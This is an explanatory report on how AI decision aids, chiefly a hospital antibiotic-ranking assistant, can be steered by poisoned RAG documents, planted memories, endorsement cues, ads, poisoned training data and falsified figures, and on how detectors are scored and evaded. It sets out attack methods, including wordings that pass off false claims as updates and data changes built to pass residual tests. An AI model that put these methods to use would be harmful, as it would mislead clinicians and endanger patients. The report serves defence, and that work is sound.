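# Detecting When an AI Decision Aid Has Been Steered by Corrupted Inputs

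## What a decision aid is and where corruption enters

A decision aid is an AI system that recommends or ranks options while a person or organisation makes the decision. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes the typical medical case, in which software analyses a patient's details and shows a doctor a prioritised list of treatments to weigh alongside whatever else they know. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use.

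Many hospitals already use such software. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI (software that classifies patients or gives them risk scores) in their electronic record systems, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology. Fewer had generative AI, which writes text. TechTarget's *Survey*, which reports on a study of 2,174 hospitals, counts 31.5% as early adopters that year.

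Many newer aids use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection, called the corpus, and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which bases its answer on them. The advice then depends on the documents as much as on the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that "an attacker need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt". A corrupted input is any data, document or stored memory that someone has altered or planted to change what the aid recommends. Steering is the resulting shift in recommendations toward an outcome that someone else chose, without an obvious malfunction.

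### One recommendation and its inputs

In an invented example, a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant which of three antibiotics, A, B or C, to prescribe for a patient with a urinary infection and weak kidneys. The assistant uses ward usage figures and documents to rank the drugs and give a short reason. With clean inputs it ranks A first, but someone who profits from sales of B would prefer to see B there. Real systems are built similarly. For example, *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound care aid that combines fixed computations on patient records with passages retrieved from documents.

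The usage figures arrive every night through a data feed. For each drug they give the opening stock, deliveries, doses given, closing stock, and the number of patients whom doctors switched to a different drug. The assistant treats a low number of switches as a sign that the drug works on this ward, so removing a few switches from B's record moves B up the ranking. Nurses record the doses, pharmacists correct the stock counts, and the supplier of the dispensing cabinets maintains the software in between, so a fair number of people can write to the feed. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators among those whose ordinary jobs let them enter data on which a hospital's AI depends. The paper is about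 training data, the examples from which a model learns, but largely the same people handle the data that a system reads at run time.

The corpus holds treatment guidelines, the hospital's list of approved drugs, safety notices and study summaries. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) lists three ways for an outsider to get text into such a collection: an automatic intake channel, a mechanism open to contributions, and a compromised indexing pipeline. In the hospital these would be a nightly job that fetches pages from outside websites, a shared upload folder, and a contractor's account. A poisoned document is one that someone adds to the corpus, or edits there, to steer the answers to certain questions, and it can look ordinary. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests clinical reasoning systems against misleading passages. It uses excerpts from outdated guidelines, passages that match a case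 to a similar-looking disease, reversed contraindications, and subtle support for a wrong option.

Researchers have studied how to attack this entry point far more than how to defend it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 cover attacks on the stored knowledge before any retrieval. Of the 56 defence papers they collected, only 4 focus mainly on defences at that point, which protect the integrity and origin of the collection. Most of the others cover ways to catch the bad text later.

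### How retrieval picks the passages

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes the standard procedure. An encoder model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question. A similarity function then scores each document against the question, and the system passes the k highest-scoring documents to the language model, a step called top-k selection.

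Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the doctor's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A document's score is the first number in its embedding times 0.8, plus the second times 0.6. This sum is the dot product. It equals the cosine similarity, the other common measure, because all the embeddings here are vectors of length 1.

| Document | Embedding | Score |
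|---|---|---|
| Guideline on urinary infections | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Dosing table for weak kidneys | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| Notice on antibiotic stocks | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.60 |
| Visitor parking rules | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

With k = 2, the model receives the guideline and the dosing table. Now someone adds a page that recommends B for patients with weak kidneys, and its embedding is (0.96, 0.28). The page scores 0.94 and takes second place, because the score measures how close its subject is to the query, not whether its claims are true. The dosing table, which carried the warning about B, drops to third and never reaches the model. A single added page has therefore both introduced a false claim and displaced the evidence against it, yet an audit of the older documents would find them all unchanged.

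Engineers control the encoder, the index and the value of k. Corrupting any of these could change which documents the system retrieves for every question, but it takes deeper access than uploading a page. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the embedding model among the places where failures can begin.

### From memory to the prescription

The assistant also keeps notes between sessions, for instance that this ward avoids C in patients over eighty. For the most part nobody types these notes in; the system writes them. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four occasions on which it may do so:

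- when a text explicitly asks it to remember something;
- when a standing instruction to save relevant information seems to apply;
- when it condenses a session that has ended or grown too long;
- when it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

An outsider without direct access to the system's memory can still influence it through a web page, email or document that the system processes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats any context the system observes as a possible influence on what it stores.

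Once a note is stored, the aid retrieves it in later sessions as trusted knowledge. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking a note's provenance, the record of where an input came from, who wrote it and what has happened to it since. Deleting the poisoned page may not undo the effect, because the note can remain. The harm can also extend beyond a ranking of drugs. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) considers a records assistant whose corrupted memory redirects patient identifiers, so that a clinician receives the wrong patient's file.

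The question, figures, passages and notes now reach the language model as one stretch of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of such applications to data and instructions sharing a channel, which lets planted text act as a command. A false statement of fact may be enough to steer the model without a command, because the generating model treats retrieved evidence as trustworthy by default, as Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRIS*. Only developers can change the model itself, by training it, and corruption there could bias its answers even when every input is clean. In the hospital example, the model works as designed, but it starts from a false premise and reaches the conclusion that the premise supports.

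The display then shows the ranking, the reason and links to the passages. The vendor and the hospital's software team control the display, and someone with their access could reverse the order on the screen even if the software had computed it correctly. The FDA recommends that software show the professional any relevant unknowns, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". That helps when a cabinet sends no figures or reports negative stock. But the software can only flag a value that some check has already recognised as bad, so an altered switch count within the normal range would not be flagged.

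The doctor comes last and makes the final decision by writing the prescription. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Position* that an attack succeeds only if the wrong output survives into the final decision, so an analysis that leaves out the person overstates the damage. How much protection the doctor adds has to be measured, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. Each prescription of B also adds to B's usage figures. If the assistant counts frequent use in a drug's favour, this creates a feedback loop in which earlier steering produces genuine data that supports recommending B.

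### Steering and its look-alikes

Several ordinary troubles also change what an aid recommends, and a detector has to cope with all of them.

Honest error is the most common source of corrupted inputs. A nurse enters 50 doses instead of 5, or an import job loads the same file twice. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, notes that unintentional errors and duplications can also harm a system's performance. Steering is deliberate, but a single wrong number isn't enough to distinguish it from an honest error. A difference may appear over many entries, since careless mistakes are unlikely to favour B every time.

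Drift means that the inputs have changed because the world has changed. For example, a resistant strain spreads, and doctors really do switch patients away from A more often. The NSA offers a rule of thumb for telling drift from poisoning, but it is weak in both directions. Under this rule, gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker. However, an attacker can move the switch counts by just one patient a week, and some drift is sudden. One of the NSA's own examples of drift is a data pipeline whose units change from miles to kilometres.

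A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood that its inputs do not support. When a model has been steered, a passage in the corpus does support the falsehood. The link leads to that passage and the answer reports it faithfully, so a check of the answer against its sources passes. Bin Munir and colleagues criticize hallucination detectors as a defence because the detectors examine the output but not the integrity of the retrieved evidence.

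An openly broken system is the easiest to recognise, because it times out, returns nothing or recommends a drug that the hospital does not stock, and staff report it to IT. NIST calls an attack meant to cause this kind of failure an availability breakdown. Steering is a type of integrity violation, NIST's term for an attack that makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's objective.

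### Why no visibly bad answer appears

B is an antibiotic with legitimate uses, so a pharmacist who reviews one recommendation of B will usually find it defensible, and for some patients it will be the best choice. The corruption shows, if at all, in how often the assistant puts B first, which has risen from 20 patients in a hundred to 35, and people will notice the rise only if someone is counting. Outcomes are also slow to reveal the problem, because most patients recover on B and nobody sees how the same patient would have done on A.

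Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which poisoned training feedback leads a clinical language model to give biased medication advice. They estimate that detection would take 6 to 12 months because the bias "appears as clinical variation". The scenario is hypothetical, so the figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. The same reasoning applies to corrupted inputs, because doctors and wards already differ in their habits and a modest shift can look like ordinary variation.

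An attacker has a motive to keep the shift modest. Fan and colleagues argue that people stop relying on the aid after a few conspicuous errors, which leaves the attacker with no influence.

### The attacker

This report assumes that the attacker can write to at least one source the aid reads, but cannot change the model or the detector. NIST calls this ability resource control, the power to modify documents or web pages that a system takes in at run time, and distinguishes it from model control, the power to alter the model's parameters. The attacker may be an outsider whose page is collected by a nightly job, or an employee who enters figures as part of their work. The assumption excludes an administrator who can switch off the alarm.

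An attacker who cannot change the detector may still know a great deal about it. Bin Munir and colleagues divide this knowledge into four levels. An attacker at the first level is unaware of any defence. One at the second knows the defence's design but not its settings, one at the third also knows which model does the checking, and one at the fourth knows the thresholds too. They ran experiments for the two lower levels and could only reason about the upper two. An attacker who knows the detector and shapes the corruption to pass it is called an adaptive attacker, and a result obtained against an unaware attacker may not hold against an adaptive one.

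Attackers also differ in how many answers they want to change. One may target a single known question, while the seller of B wants to change the answers to all future questions about urinary infections, however doctors phrase them. Xu and colleagues found such broad aims in 31 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, but in only 2 of the 56 defence papers. Some of the attack papers involve extracting data rather than steering answers.

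### How to score a detector

A detector gives each document, figure or recommendation a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold, and any item that scores at or above it raises an alarm. Suppose a hospital tests a detector on 1,000 documents, 100 of which it knows are corrupted.

| Suspicion score | Corrupted | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 18 |
| Medium | 30 | 162 |
| Low | 10 | 720 |
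| All | 100 | 900 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean items the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of corrupted items it lets through. If the hospital flags only high scores, it flags 18 of the 900 clean documents, a false-positive rate of 2%, and misses 40 of the 100 corrupted ones, a miss rate of 40%. If it flags medium scores as well, the miss rate falls to 10%, but it flags 180 clean documents, a false-positive rate of 20%. Each of these settings is an operating point, which is the threshold at which someone runs the detector, together with the two error rates that result.

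AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random corrupted item scores above a random clean one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table yields 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one corrupted and one clean item. The corrupted item scores higher in 74,520 of them and ties in 13,140, so the AUROC is (74,520 + 6,570) / 90,000, or about 0.90.

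The AUROC is 0.90 whether the hospital misses 40% of the corrupted documents or 10%, so without an operating point, staff can't tell from it how often the detector will miss corrupted documents or raise false alarms. The example assumes that one in ten documents is corrupted to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real corpus the share would probably be far smaller, and most alarms could then be false even at a 2% false-positive rate.

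## How corrupted text changes a recommendation

A page in the hospital's corpus that promotes B can change a recommendation only if the retriever selects it for a doctor's question and the language model then adopts its claim over any passages that contradict it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Most later attacks with poisoned documents build on the attack in that paper.

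### What a planted document must do

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the doctor's question would match it closely enough to be retrieved, but it would contain no claim for the model to adopt. A persuasive paragraph about B might be worded so differently from the question that the retriever doesn't return it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one that matches the question and one that supports the attacker's answer. For an attacker who cannot inspect the retriever, they used the question itself, word for word, as the matching part.

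The researchers tested the attack on three public collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. From each collection they took 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a wrong answer for each question and planted five texts to support it. The system retrieved five passages for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attacker's answer appeared for 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. With seven other models, the figures ranged from 88% to 98%.

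Zou and colleagues also ran attacks that aimed at only one of the conditions. These are the results on NQ with PaLM 2:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both together | 96% | 97% |

The question alone filled every place but almost never changed the answer. The false passage alone filled about half the places, and the attack still succeeded for 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, the false passage filled 99% of the places, presumably because a passage written to answer a question tends to resemble it, and the attack succeeded every time. A filter that looks for copied questions would therefore miss some working attacks.

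The experiment made the generation condition easy to meet. With five planted texts and five places in the search results, planted text made up 96% of the passages the model received on NQ, so it rarely received one that contradicted the false claim. In the hospital, the results would usually still include the treatment guideline.

### From five passages to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, doubted that an attacker could usually plant so many texts. For most of the 50 ordinary questions they examined, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. Five planted texts overwhelm that evidence, but they take more effort to plant and give a detector more signs to find, including their resemblance to one another.

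Zhang and colleagues then limited every attack to a single text per question. With GPT-4o writing the answers, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to between 52% and 67%, depending on the collection. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 84% to 89%. Its text describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest finding, which can lead the model to disregard the four passages that contradict it.

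Retrieving more documents is a weak defence on its own. CorruptRAG succeeded about as often when the system retrieved 30 passages as when it retrieved five. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) placed one planted passage among 19 clean ones and still got the attacker's answer for 83% of questions from one small model and 93% from another. Whether the planted passage came first or last made little difference.

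A high rank does not guarantee success either. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question. Each told a longer story in which invented events overturn the accepted answer and a list of institutions endorses the new one. On NQ, with the small model Llama 3 8B, this worked for 88% of the questions, while a single PoisonedRAG text worked for 32%. Yet a planted text ranked first for 90% of the questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. The comparison is rough because the rank figures also count texts planted for other questions, and each result comes from one run.

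ToxicRAG's success rate fell to between 61% and 63% on MS-MARCO. A planted text reached the top five for only 66% of the questions in that test, so most of the attacks that failed probably did so because no planted text was retrieved. The NQ test, by contrast, searched fewer than 130 clean passages, which made retrieval far easier than it would be in a hospital's corpus.

### Updates and corrections

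Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five wordings of the same falsehood on the same questions. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, and planted one document for each. A plain assertion, taken from PoisonedRAG, just states the wrong answer. An appeal to authority, taken from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), supports the wrong answer with a chain of evidence and expert sources. An instruction tells the model what to answer. A denial names the correct answer and calls it a common mistake. An update, taken from CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as no longer true.

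The table shows average success rates across the three collections. The cheaper models include Mistral 7B and GPT-5-mini. The frontier models are GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

| Wording | Four cheaper models | Four frontier models | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 55% | 43% | 41% |
| Appeal to authority | 74% | 49% | 38% |
| Instruction | 78% | 58% | 55% |
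| Denial | 84% | 53% | 40% |
| Update | 77% | 65% | 79% |

Denial was the most effective wording against the cheaper models, but its effectiveness fell the most against the frontier models. The update's effectiveness fell much less, and it was by far the most effective wording against GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but cannot use that knowledge to tell whether a fact has changed since. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not test it directly.

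If it is right, the weakness is hard to remove, because organisations adopt RAG largely to give the model information newer than its training data. Hospital guidance changes when resistance spreads or a safety notice appears, so a page stating that new resistance data have overtaken the advice to prefer A is the sort of page the corpus ought to contain. Readers can't tell from the wording whether the data exist, so someone has to check the claim or the page's origin.

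The denial experiments also show that a poisoned passage may contain the right answer. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial and left only the assertion, the attack's success rate fell by 17 percentage points on average across four models. A check that searches the retrieved text for the correct answer would find it in such a passage, even though the passage argues against it.

Newer models were not consistently safer. Averaged over the three collections, the update succeeded for 46% of questions with GPT-4o, 84% with GPT-5.2 and 79% with GPT-5.5. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found large differences between model families, from 7 successes in 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 to 14 with Llama 4, although 15 scenarios are too few to rank the models reliably.

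The absolute percentages are safer to compare within one study than between studies. Zhang and colleagues reported 85% to 89% for the rewritten version of their update attack on GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues got only 36% to 57% when they ran it on a model of the same name. Both teams used the same three question sets and retrieved five passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues dropped questions that the clean system got wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

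All of these tests also use questions with one correct answer, such as the number of episodes in a television season. An attacker may be able to change a recommendation between three defensible antibiotics without saying anything false about any of them, because that choice has no single correct answer.

### Steering without falsehood about the options

An endorsement or a popularity claim can shift a ranking while the options themselves stay the same. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of options in which one was slightly better than the rest by measurable criteria, then attached a cue to one of the weaker options. In the shopping task, an invented claim about high sales, added without changing the product's own description, cut the share of correct picks from 86% to 66.5% for GPT-4o and from 86.5% to 62.5% for Gemini 2.5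 Pro.

In a hiring task, an invented endorsement of a weaker candidate made GPT-4o less accurate only when the candidates were closely matched. The best candidate met all three of the employer's criteria. When the rivals met two, the endorsement cut correct choices from 85% to 73.5%. When they met only one, GPT-4o chose correctly about 99% of the time with or without the endorsement.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a similar pattern for brand names. Across 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in how language models ranked products, and brand explained 1.2%. Brand mattered most for products of middling quality, where it worked as a tiebreaker. This suggests that a cue is unlikely to push a bad drug to the top, but A, B and C in the hospital example are close options, so a small nudge may be enough to reorder them.

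How strong is such a nudge? Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured it in money. They showed a model two products that matched in price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of the descriptions. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price is what the sentence is worth to the model. For headphones and GPT-4o, the results were:

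| Added sentence | Extra price it offset |
|---|---|
| Recommendation by audio experts | 19.8% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% |
| Neutral factual sentence | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the added sentence, whether that sentence called it a best-seller or was neutral. An audit that only counted choices between equal options would have rated the two sentences as equally strong, although one was worth more than six times as much as the other. A hospital would have the same problem if it tested its assistant with two identical drugs and added an endorsement to one. The test would show that the endorsement can decide a choice between equal drugs, but not whether it could outweigh a real advantage.

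The endorser's field of expertise also mattered. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9%, while one from experts in a relevant field was worth 21.6%. If this carries over to medicine, an endorsement of B would move the ranking most when it came from a body that sounds qualified to give it.

One of the strongest effects came from two equivalent statements that would both pass a fact-check. Buecheler and colleagues described one product as kept by nine in ten buyers and the other as returned by one in ten. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price for the product with the favourable wording, whereas Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference.

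These results come from simulated shopping, with six pairs of products in each category and mostly older models. The price measure is a poor basis for ranking models because it combines a cue's effect with the model's sensitivity to price. An endorsement can also be legitimate evidence. If an infectious-disease society really does prefer B, the assistant should take that into account. Whether the endorsement counts as steering depends on who put it there and why, which is seldom clear from its wording.

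### Labelled drug advertisements

The closest test to the hospital example used real, clearly labelled advertisements. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on the experiment, which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published as *Ad-verse Effects* in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026. The researchers gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or immediately after a drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment choices.

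The models chose the drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, a rise of 12.6 percentage points. The effect varied widely, and in four cases models went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time. The analysis covered 258,559 responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall rise.

The models often shifted between treatments that were all clinically appropriate. The first author, Mahmud Omar, said the model's "preference among several reasonable options changed after seeing the ad". The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, which limits the danger to any one patient. However, the answers gave little sign of the influence. In a subset of free-text responses, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, although more repeated its claims.

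The shift is similar in size to that in the hospital example, where B rises from 20 first places in a hundred to 35. But the experiment ensured that the model read the advertisement, whereas a promotional page in a corpus would first have to satisfy the retrieval condition. The researchers did not study whether the changed answers affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health. They recommend, among other things, running an AI system with and without promotional material and comparing the results, which works only if the tester knows which material to remove.

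Style may matter as well as labelling. Earlier in 2026 the Mount Sinai group reported that language models accepted false medical claims more often when the claims were written like clinical notes than when they were written like forum posts. A hospital corpus contains many documents written like clinical notes.

### Planted memories

Companies have tried to plant preferences in the memory of AI assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft described websites with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and either remember the site as a trusted source or recommend the company in future. Some requests also included whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

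Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the cases involved real businesses, not criminal groups. Free software for adding such buttons to a website helps explain the spread, since marketing departments can use it without technical skill.

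In the hospital, a pharmacist might click such a button on a supplier's page and forget about it. If the assistant reads its saved notes in every session, the planted preference will reach the model even when it doesn't resemble a doctor's question. It may also affect answers to questions the supplier never anticipated.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference or how many later recommendations changed. It notes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The search also covered links in email, so the number of such buttons on the web could be much larger. The evidence shows that ordinary firms have the motive and the tools, but not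 how large the effect is.

A planted memory is easier to trace than a cleverly worded document. Many assistants let users view and delete saved memories, and the link used to plant a memory contains the request. Microsoft published search queries for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". A company could avoid those words, so an empty search result does not prove that no memory was planted.

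### Corrupted training data

A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* replaced 0.001% of language models' training tokens, the word fragments they learn from, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

The amount of poison needed to compromise a model may not grow with the model's size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If an attack instead required a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would need more poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, or several thousand pages of text.

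Those documents installed backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear when the input contains a particular trigger. The seller of B would want a general preference with no trigger, so the figure of 250 may not apply. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that one number fits every case. A model's sensitivity to gibberish or unwanted language switches in its training data depended on its size and on how far its training had progressed.

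The planted text also has to survive the preparation of the training set. Earlier work focused on sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a broader route, in which outsiders add content to other people's web pages. Its method, HalfLife, estimates whether such text remains after developers collect web pages, extract the text and filter it.

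A hospital can do little about this directly. The bias came with the model, so the hospital could compare every document and figure with a clean snapshot (a dated copy of the inputs that someone has checked and frozen) and find no difference.

### Traces and duration

An investigator would look in a different place for each form of corruption.

| Form | Visible trace | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
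| Several passages aimed at one question | Similar documents that fill most of the top places for that question | Until someone removes enough of them |
| One passage posing as an update or correction | A passage that dismisses the accepted answer, sometimes with the question copied into it | Until someone removes it, or longer if the aid has saved a note based on it |
| Endorsement, popularity claim or favourable wording | A sentence that adds nothing about the option's own qualities and may be true | As long as the sentence stays in a document that the aid retrieves |
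| Advertisement next to the question | The advertisement in the input; the answer often fails to mention it | While the advertisement remains in the input |
| Planted memory | An entry among the saved notes, and a link with the request inside it | Across sessions, until someone deletes the entry |
| Corrupted training data | Nothing in the current inputs; at most a pattern across many answers | Until developers retrain or replace the model |

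## Anomaly tests on numerical data, and what they cannot see

The seller of B could also leave the documents alone and alter the ward usage figures. Numbers give a defender one advantage over text, because many of them have to agree with each other. The doses the wards give should add up to the doses the pharmacy supplies, within counting error. Electricity grid operators have long used such relations to find faulty meters, and much of the research on deliberate tampering comes from their field.

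### The residual test

Suppose one ward reports giving 100 doses of drug B on one night, another ward reports 50, and the pharmacy reports a total of 150. Late entries and miscounts give each figure a random error with a standard deviation of 2 doses. The hospital wants to know two quantities, how many doses each ward actually gave, and it has three measurements. The extra measurement lets it check the figures against each other.

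The general form is z = Hx + e. Here z is the list of m measurements, x is the list of n unknown quantities, e is the list of random errors, and H is a table of numbers that states how each measurement depends on the unknowns. In the example, m is 3, n is 2, and H is:

| Measurement | Ward A's true use | Ward B's true use |
|---|---|---|
| Ward A's report | 1 | 0 |
| Ward B's report | 0 | 1 |
| Pharmacy total | 1 | 1 |

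The test has three steps:

1. Find the values of x that fit the measurements best. This estimate is written x̂.
2. Compute the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the measurements that the fitted values leave unexplained. Divide each entry by the standard deviation of its error, square the results and add them up.
3. Compare the sum with a threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, here 1. Clean data then exceed 3.84 on 5% of nights.

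The clean figures fit perfectly and give a sum of 0. Suppose someone changes only ward A's report, raising it to 120. The wards then add up to 170, but the pharmacy total is still 150. The best fit spreads the gap of 20 evenly over the three figures, giving 113.3 doses for ward A, 43.3 for ward B and 156.7 for the total. Each figure is off by 6.7, so the sum is 3 × (6.67 / 2)², or about 33, far above the threshold.

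The alarm doesn't identify the altered figure, because all three residuals are the same size. The test can also miss small changes. Raising ward A's report by 6 gives a sum of 3.0, which passes, while raising it by 7 gives 4.1, which triggers the alarm. With ordinary errors added, a change of 6 would cause an alarm on about 41% of nights. Clean data would cause about 18 false alarms a year.

### Changes that agree with each other

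Suppose instead that someone raises both ward A's report and the pharmacy total by 20. The figures are now 120, 50 and 170. They add up, so the fit is perfect and the sum is 0, as it was for the clean data.

This attack works for any system of the form z = Hx + e. To shift the estimate of the unknown quantities by c, the attacker adds a = Hc to the measurements. The best fit then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before. A stricter threshold would therefore flag attacked nights no more often than the same nights without the attack. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proved this for electricity grids and named the method false data injection. A poisoned document that agrees with the rest of the corpus can pass a check for contradictions in much the same way.

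Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who can write to any m − n + 1 of the measurements can always find a way to alter them without changing the residual. In the hospital, that number is two. Someone who controls both ward reports but not the pharmacy total could raise ward A's figure by 20 and lower ward B's by 20. The two figures would still add up to the same total, so the residual would not change.

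The guarantee overstates what an attacker needs in a large system, where each measurement depends on only a few unknowns. One test grid had 300 buses (junctions) and 1,122 meters, so an attacker would need more than 800 meters for the guarantee to apply. But Liu and colleagues found that 10 meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into a chosen quantity, and that an attacker who looked for the weakest point needed only 4. An attacker with a random 30% of the meters succeeded in about 60% of trials on this grid, but in only about 10% on a grid with 118 buses.

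They stress that the attacker must know H, which power companies usually keep secret. That requirement is easier to meet in a hospital, where H describes little more than how the ward figures add up to the total.

The switch counts, which also affect the ranking, are easier to corrupt unnoticed than the doses because nothing in the example ties the counts to any other figure. A figure that appears in no relation has a residual of zero whatever anyone enters.

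### Nonlinear systems and learned detectors

The 2009 proof covers linear relations, in which the measurements are sums of multiples of the unknowns. Real grids run on alternating current, whose equations are nonlinear. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the result to nonlinear equations with a geometric argument. The combinations of measurements that physics allows form a curved surface, and the residual test measures how far the data lie from that surface. Moving the data along the surface does not change that distance.

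To show that such changes don't require inside knowledge, they trained a neural network on past measurements, using the general form of the power equations but not the details of the particular grid. They tried it on six standard test grids with 14 to 200 buses, using 1,440 simulated sets of measurements for each. The two detectors were the chi-squared test and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data and flags whatever it rebuilds badly. Both detectors' thresholds were meant to let 95% of clean data through.

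| Relative size of the change | Altered data that passed the chi-squared test | Altered data that passed the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

At size 1, the chi-squared test flagged 4.9% of the altered data, about the same rate as for clean data. Larger changes were slightly easier to catch because the network had learned the surface imperfectly. The attack was weaker when the network had less history to learn from, and it failed much more often when the attacker could alter only a few meters.

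Xiao and Weng's conclusion that better detector design alone cannot overcome the limit is convincing for detectors that check only whether the data are consistent. A detector can also check whether a consistent state is usual. Wang, Tindemans and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach*, trained an autoencoder on data from normal hours of a 118-bus grid. They then lowered the reported demand at three points by 15% and adjusted the generator and line readings to match, so the residual test could not detect the changes. The autoencoder flagged 93.6% of the altered hours and 3.5% of the clean ones.

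The detector succeeded because the altered readings, though physically possible, formed a combination that rarely occurred in normal operation, and the simulated attacker had made no effort to avoid this. The margin could be thin. In an illustrated case with a 10% reduction, the error score rose to 7.53 against an alarm threshold of 7.25. Boyaci, Umunnakwe and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks*, also caught changes that passed the residual test, using a neural network built to follow the layout of the grid. Their attacks were likewise designed to pass the residual test but not to evade the learned detector. An adaptive attacker would keep the false state within the normal range. That range is wide in a hospital, where 120 doses on ward A might be odd in July but ordinary in January.

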